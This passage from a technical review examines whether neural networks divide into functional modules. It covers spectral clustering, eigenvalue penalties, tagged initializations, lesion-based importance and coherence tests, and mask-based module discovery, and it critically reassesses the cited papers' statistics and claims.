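Rescaling the weights around a neuron, though, can make the graph more clusterable without changing the network's function. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights that add up to 1, all from its own cluster, and outgoing weights that add up to 1, all to other clusters. Half of its weight crosses the boundary. If you multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the incoming weights add up to 10 and the outgoing weights to 0.1, so only about 1% of its weight crosses, even though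 the network is no easier to take apart.

A penalty on the eigenvalues would reward this trick. After every training step, the researchers therefore rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias so that their squares summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

The same problem affects the n-cuts of ordinary MLPs, because the researchers measured them on the trained weights without rescaling. Ordinary training doesn't reward exploiting the trick, but each neuron's scale is still partly arbitrary, and a different scale would change the n-cut of both the network and its shuffles. Weight penalties also favor a particular scale. For a given function, the L2 penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. Comparisons between networks with and without such a penalty may therefore partly reflect scale. Fixing the scale before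 every measurement would be a simple remedy. Qian and colleagues do part of this by rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length before they look for clusters.

The researchers tested the penalty on small MLPs, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, because computing eigenvalues was slow. (They discovered just before publication that a coding problem had caused much of the delay.)

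The second method takes much less computation, because it changes only the starting weights and then trains the network as usual. It gives each hidden neuron one of 10 tags at random, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About a tenth of the connections join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1).

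| MLP trained on MNIST | Trained n-cut | Shuffle mean | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Small, unpruned, eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Small, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Small, pruned, eigenvalue penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |
| Standard, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 98.4% |
| Standard, pruned, tagged start | 5.75 | 9.20 | 98.3% |

Filan and colleagues overstate the success of the eigenvalue penalty when they conclude that it makes networks more clusterable "both in absolute and relative terms" with little loss of accuracy. With pruning, the penalty widens the gap between trained networks and shuffles, but the error rate rises from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half. Without pruning, accuracy is unharmed, but the networks are clearly less clusterable than their shuffles. The penalty may have been aimed at the wrong number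 of parts. It acted on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, which encourages a division into four parts, while the n-cut measures a division into 12.

The tagged start works far better in MLPs. After pruning, about 48% of the edge weight crosses cluster boundaries, compared with 74% in ordinary networks, and accuracy is essentially unchanged. Much of this difference is probably left over from the initial pattern, since weights between differently tagged neurons start out smaller and pruning is more likely to delete them. Still, the result shows that a much more clusterable network can classify digits just as well, and that ordinary training doesn't reach such a network unless it starts near one.

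The method largely failed in CNNs. The researchers used a milder version, multiplying weights between units with different tags by 0.8 and weights between units with the same tag by 2.8. The unpruned small CNNs became slightly more clusterable than versions of themselves with shuffled weights, but the pruned small CNNs and the VGG networks did not.

### Separation without specialization

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, applied the idea of training for separation to language models as well. They adapted the spectral clustering method to one layer's weights at a time and used a simpler score, the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. A network trained normally on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an arbitrary division. They call such clusters "highly enmeshed".

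This agrees with the modest effects in the 2021 paper, although the two scores aren't interchangeable. The figure of 0.6 may overstate how clusterable the network is, since a clustering algorithm usually finds a better division than an arbitrary one, even on random weights.

Golechha and colleagues then fixed the clusters in advance, usually as four equal blocks of neurons, and rewarded the network during training for keeping weight inside them. Separation was easy to achieve. A one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully separated.

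It also made circuits smaller. A circuit here is what remains of the network after an automatic procedure deletes every connection not needed for a given class. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than those of the separated one. The training penalized only 1,024 connections out of about 271,000 parameters, so the circuits must have shrunk mainly because the network was organized differently.

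But the clusters were no more specialized than before. In the separated CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialized in classes. In a version of Google's Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized by topic with or without the separation. An earlier workshop paper on the same project, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), had reported that the method finds clusters with different, disjoint and smaller circuits. Of those benefits, the smaller circuits held up best. The researchers suggest that they may have been looking for specialization at the wrong level of detail.

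Another option is to limit the number of connections without choosing clusters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. On simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable ones. The team did not measure clusterability, so it is unknown whether spectral clustering would find these circuits from the weights alone.

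## Do the clusters do distinct jobs?

Strong weights inside a cluster show which neurons could influence each other, but not what the neurons compute. A large weight matters little if the neuron behind it is rarely active. The graph omits the signs of the weights, so two strong connections that cancel out look the same as two that reinforce each other. Even the networks that memorized random labels had clusters. Researchers have to run the network to find out whether a cluster has a function, and either disable the cluster or look for what its neurons respond to.

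### Disabling one group at a time

The first such test, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, used a single MLP trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues divided the network into 10 clusters and lesioned (disabled) one subcluster at a time. A subcluster, which the 2020 paper calls a sub-module, is the group of neurons from one cluster in a single layer. They didn't lesion whole clusters because losing any of them would cripple the network, and because clusters mix early and late layers, which represent different things.

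To lesion a subcluster, the researchers set all the weights leading into its neurons to zero and measured the network's accuracy on test images. They called the subcluster important if it met three criteria:

- Accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.
- Accuracy fell by more than it did for any of 100 random groups of the same size in the same layer.
- The subcluster contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons.

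Nine of the 24 subclusters qualified. The largest drop in accuracy, 18.7 percentage points, came from removing one that made up about a quarter of the first hidden layer. Removing random groups of that size lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average. Removing any of five other subclusters lowered accuracy more than removing any of its random comparison groups, but by less than a point.

Random groups are a weak baseline for this network, because dropout trained it to work with a random half of its neurons missing, but not with a group of strongly connected neurons missing. If strongly connected neurons carry similar information, perhaps about the same part of the picture, a random lesion leaves most of that information in place, while a cluster lesion removes it. The test therefore shows that the neurons in a cluster matter as a group, but they could still be near-copies of one another.

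### The dependency graph

Filan and colleagues then lesioned pairs of important subclusters in different layers, with X in the earlier layer and Y in the later one. They counted Y as important given X if also lesioning Y lowered accuracy by more than one further percentage point, and if lesioning the pair lowered accuracy more than lesioning X with any of 50 random groups of neurons the size of Y. They tested whether X was important given Y in the same way.

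They reasoned that if Y stops mattering once X is removed, all the useful information reaching Y must come from X. Likewise, if X stops mattering once Y is removed, everything X sends must go to Y. In either case, they drew an arrow from X to Y.

Some arrows have good support. Removing one subcluster in the last hidden layer reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, and removing one in the first layer reduced it by 18.7 points. Removing both reduced accuracy no more than removing the first-layer one alone.

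Other arrows are doubtful, including those between subclusters of the same cluster, which Filan and colleagues took as a sign that the clusters were internally connected. In one such pair, separate lesions caused losses of 3.5 and 2.8 points, and the double lesion caused a loss of 6.3, the sum of the two. If the later subcluster had received all its information from the earlier one, lesioning it as well should have caused no further loss. In another pair, the separate losses were 4.3 and 2.8 points, and the joint loss was 24. The later subclusters in both pairs counted as unimportant only because lesioning some random group did as much damage, which isn't evidence that information flows between the subclusters in either pair. Filan and colleagues did describe this analysis as exploratory.

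### A systematic test

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, first released in October 2021 under another title, Hod, Filan and colleagues extended the lesion tests to more networks and added tests of what the neurons respond to. In an idealized modular network, every sub-task is necessary, and only one group of neurons performs it and does nothing else. Removing a group would therefore hurt performance, and the neurons within a group would respond to the same features. They called the first property importance and the second coherence, and measured both as proxies for local specialization that a computer can calculate without a person inspecting each group.

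The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the trained network into a graph. The edges are either the weights, as before, or the squared correlations between neurons' activations over a set of images. (Hod and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and so also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line.)
2. Run spectral clustering, either on the whole network at once or on each layer together with its neighbors. The whole-network version used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet.
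3. Split any cluster that spans several layers into subclusters.
4. For each subcluster, draw 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
5. Measure the importance and coherence of the subcluster and its random groups, and compare them.

Importance is the drop in test accuracy after a lesion. Coherence has three measures, two of which concern the classes:

- The class-wise range is the gap between the class whose accuracy falls most after a lesion and the class whose accuracy falls least. A large gap suggests that the group serves particular classes.
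- The visualization score comes from an image that an optimizer adjusts to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. A high score means that a single image can drive all the neurons at once, so they probably detect related features.
- The output entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the classes when it receives that image. Low entropy means that the image looks to the network like one particular class.

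The visualization score counts strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, because neurons that respond in opposite ways to a feature may still be doing related work.

### Two statistics that can disagree

Hod and colleagues ranked each subcluster among its 19 random groups and converted the rank to a percentile p. A subcluster that beats all 19 gets 0.025, and one that loses to all 19 gets 0.975. The Fisher statistic for a network with n subclusters is the average of the negative logarithms:

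Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

If the clustering were no better than chance, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98. Higher values mean that more subclusters rank near the top than expected by chance.

The effect measure compares the sizes of scores instead of their ranks. If x is a subcluster's score and μ is the average score of its random groups, the effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ) over all subclusters. It lies between 0 and 2, and equals 1 when x and μ are the same. A value of 1.05 means roughly that a subcluster scores 10% higher than a random group.

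The logarithm gives top ranks far more influence than bottom ranks, so the two statistics can point in opposite directions. Suppose half the subclusters rank first of 20 and half rank last. Their negative logarithms are 3.69 and 0.03, which gives a Fisher statistic of 1.86. This is nearly twice the chance value, although the typical subcluster is no better than chance. If the subclusters ranked first also do 1.5 times the average damage and those ranked last do 0.5 times, the effect measure is 0.93.

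Hod and colleagues treat 1 as the neutral value of the effect measure, but the true chance value is somewhat lower when damage varies a lot. Suppose the damage is zero for half of all random groups and twice the average for the other half. The harmless groups score 0 and the harmful ones score 1.33, so random groups average 0.67. An effect measure above 1 is therefore solid evidence, but one below 1 is hard to interpret.

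### What the tests found

Hod and colleagues trained five networks of each smaller type and downloaded the ImageNet networks. The table gives results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network, which are the closest to the clusters in the earlier studies. They did not run every test on every network.

| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Visualization: Fisher | Visualization: effect | Class-wise range: Fisher |
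|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.32 | 1.003 | 0.91 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.10 | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.46 | 0.871 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.72 | 1.043 | 0.49 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.061 | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | – | – | 1.13 |

There is strong evidence that some subclusters are unusually important, but much weaker evidence about typical subclusters. Across five types of network and four ways of clustering, the Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases. The effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five cases, four of them in VGG-16. There, a value of 1.205 means that removing a subcluster does about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group.

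In the CIFAR-10 VGG, the Fisher statistic of 1.50 shows that some subclusters are unusually important, while the effect measure of 0.682 suggests that the typical subcluster matters less than a random group of neurons. The low effect measure may come partly from the way it averages unequal damage and partly from the clusters themselves. These networks used L2 regularization, which can produce tiny, almost disconnected groups, and removing one of those would do less damage than removing random neurons.

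Subclusters were also coherent by visualization score in most networks. The Fisher statistics were significant in 15 of 20 cases, but in none for the small CNN. The differences from random groups were usually modest. In the ImageNet networks, a single image activated a subcluster about 9 to 22% more strongly than a random group.

Only six of the 40 results on the class-based measures were significant. In VGG-16, the subclusters did more damage than random groups but spread it more evenly over the classes. This would make sense if the subclusters handle features that many kinds of object share, such as textures. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, however, some weight-based subclusters concentrated their damage on certain classes.

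Clusters based on weights did about as well overall as clusters based on activations, which surprised Hod and colleagues because the weight-based method uses no information from running the network. This is the best evidence that a network's connections carry information about function. Oddly, the result doesn't seem to require a network that is more clusterable than its shuffled copies. The CIFAR-10 VGGs here were unpruned, and in the 2021 clusterability experiments such networks were typically no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

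In a smaller demonstration, Hod and colleagues used the task in which a network adds two digits placed side by side. For each cluster in the first hidden layer, they mapped how its neurons' activations correlated with each pixel, to see whether the clusters matched the two halves of the picture. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half, while random groups of neurons showed this pattern much less. The researchers judged the maps by eye and looked only at the first hidden layer, but in this case the clusters match a division that a person would have predicted.

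### Are the clusters just copies?

A clustering algorithm will probably group neurons that have similar weights and activations. Such a group would be coherent, and it might be important, because removing it would remove every copy of the information its neurons share. But it would be one feature stored several times, which is much less interesting than different neurons carrying out a sub-task together.

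Hod and colleagues raise this objection themselves. One of their two replies is that activation-based clustering should be better at finding copies, yet its clusters were not reliably more important or coherent than the weight-based ones. This is reasonable for the ImageNet networks, but in the CIFAR-10 VGGs the activation-based clusters had much higher visualization scores, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 against 1.46 and 1.00 for the weight-based clusters. Those VGGs used dropout, which encourages a network to store information in several neurons.

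The other reply is that VGGs trained without dropout or L2 regularization should contain fewer copies, yet they scored higher on many measures of importance and coherence. The published numbers can't support this. For these networks, the lesion results and the visualization results in the appendix are identical, down to the standard errors, so at least one set must have been copied by mistake. The numbers probably belong to the visualizations, because the standard errors are as small as those in the other visualization experiments and much smaller than those in the other lesion experiments. If so, the paper has no lesion results for these networks, and their visualization scores are evidence against the reply, because the Fisher statistic fell without regularization for all four ways of clustering, in one case from 2.67 to 1.76.

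So redundancy could explain much of the coherence, at least in the CIFAR-10 networks. Removing near-duplicate neurons before clustering would test this directly, as would comparing each subcluster with a group of equally similar neurons instead of a random group.

Even without this problem, importance and coherence would not be an explanation. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that the two proxies may not match what people find comprehensible, and that their method doesn't identify what a group does or how groups relate to each other. They recommend using it to pick out groups that deserve a closer look. Filan also notes in the thesis that only some of the groups were important and coherent.

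### Looking for the function first

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction, choosing a function and then searching for the weights responsible for it. They argued that clustering neurons can miss functional modules, because a neuron is more like a wire than a component. Two computations can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights.

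Their method freezes a trained network's weights and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each one. The training objective favors good performance on a chosen task and penalizes each weight kept. The surviving weights are the module for that task. Inverting the mask deletes only those weights, which shows whether other tasks also depend on them.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output the sums a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The network learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. In an MLP, deleting the weights needed for one sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the other sum was still 94%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that typical networks specialize but do not reuse their modules. Someone trying to read a network as a program might therefore find that separate modules are duplicates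 of the same subroutine.

They also found weights in CNNs that were needed for only one class of CIFAR-10 images. When they deleted the weights needed only for airplanes, the network began to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on other classes barely fell. Hod and colleagues found little class specialization among groups of neurons, but the two results are compatible if the network uses the same neurons for different classes but different weights between them.

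The mask method has drawbacks too. Researchers have to choose the function in advance, so they can't discover an unexpected one, which was the main attraction of clustering. Learning a mask is also a kind of training. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well, so finding a subnetwork that performs a task doesn't prove that the original network did it the same way. The inverted masks are better evidence, because they show that the network loses an ability when the weights selected by the mask are removed.

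### Are neurons the right unit?

The clustering studies put each neuron in exactly one cluster, which would be a poor way to divide a network if single neurons took part in several unrelated computations. Anthropic (2023) argued that they often do, citing a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On this view, the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of simpler features.

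Recent work has revived interest in individual neurons as units of analysis. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples of mixed neurons and now thinks researchers misread them. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

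In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in response to seemingly unrelated prompts, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts.

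These findings remove one reason to expect that clustering neurons must fail, but neither Cammarata nor Shone and Dunlap tested clusters. They studied single neurons, mostly in language models, while the clustering studies used image classifiers. Even if each neuron's job were clear, people would still need some way to group neurons, because so many are at work on every token (a word or piece of a word). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need to keep for each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Researchers could test clustering by checking whether the neurons in each cluster have related jobs.
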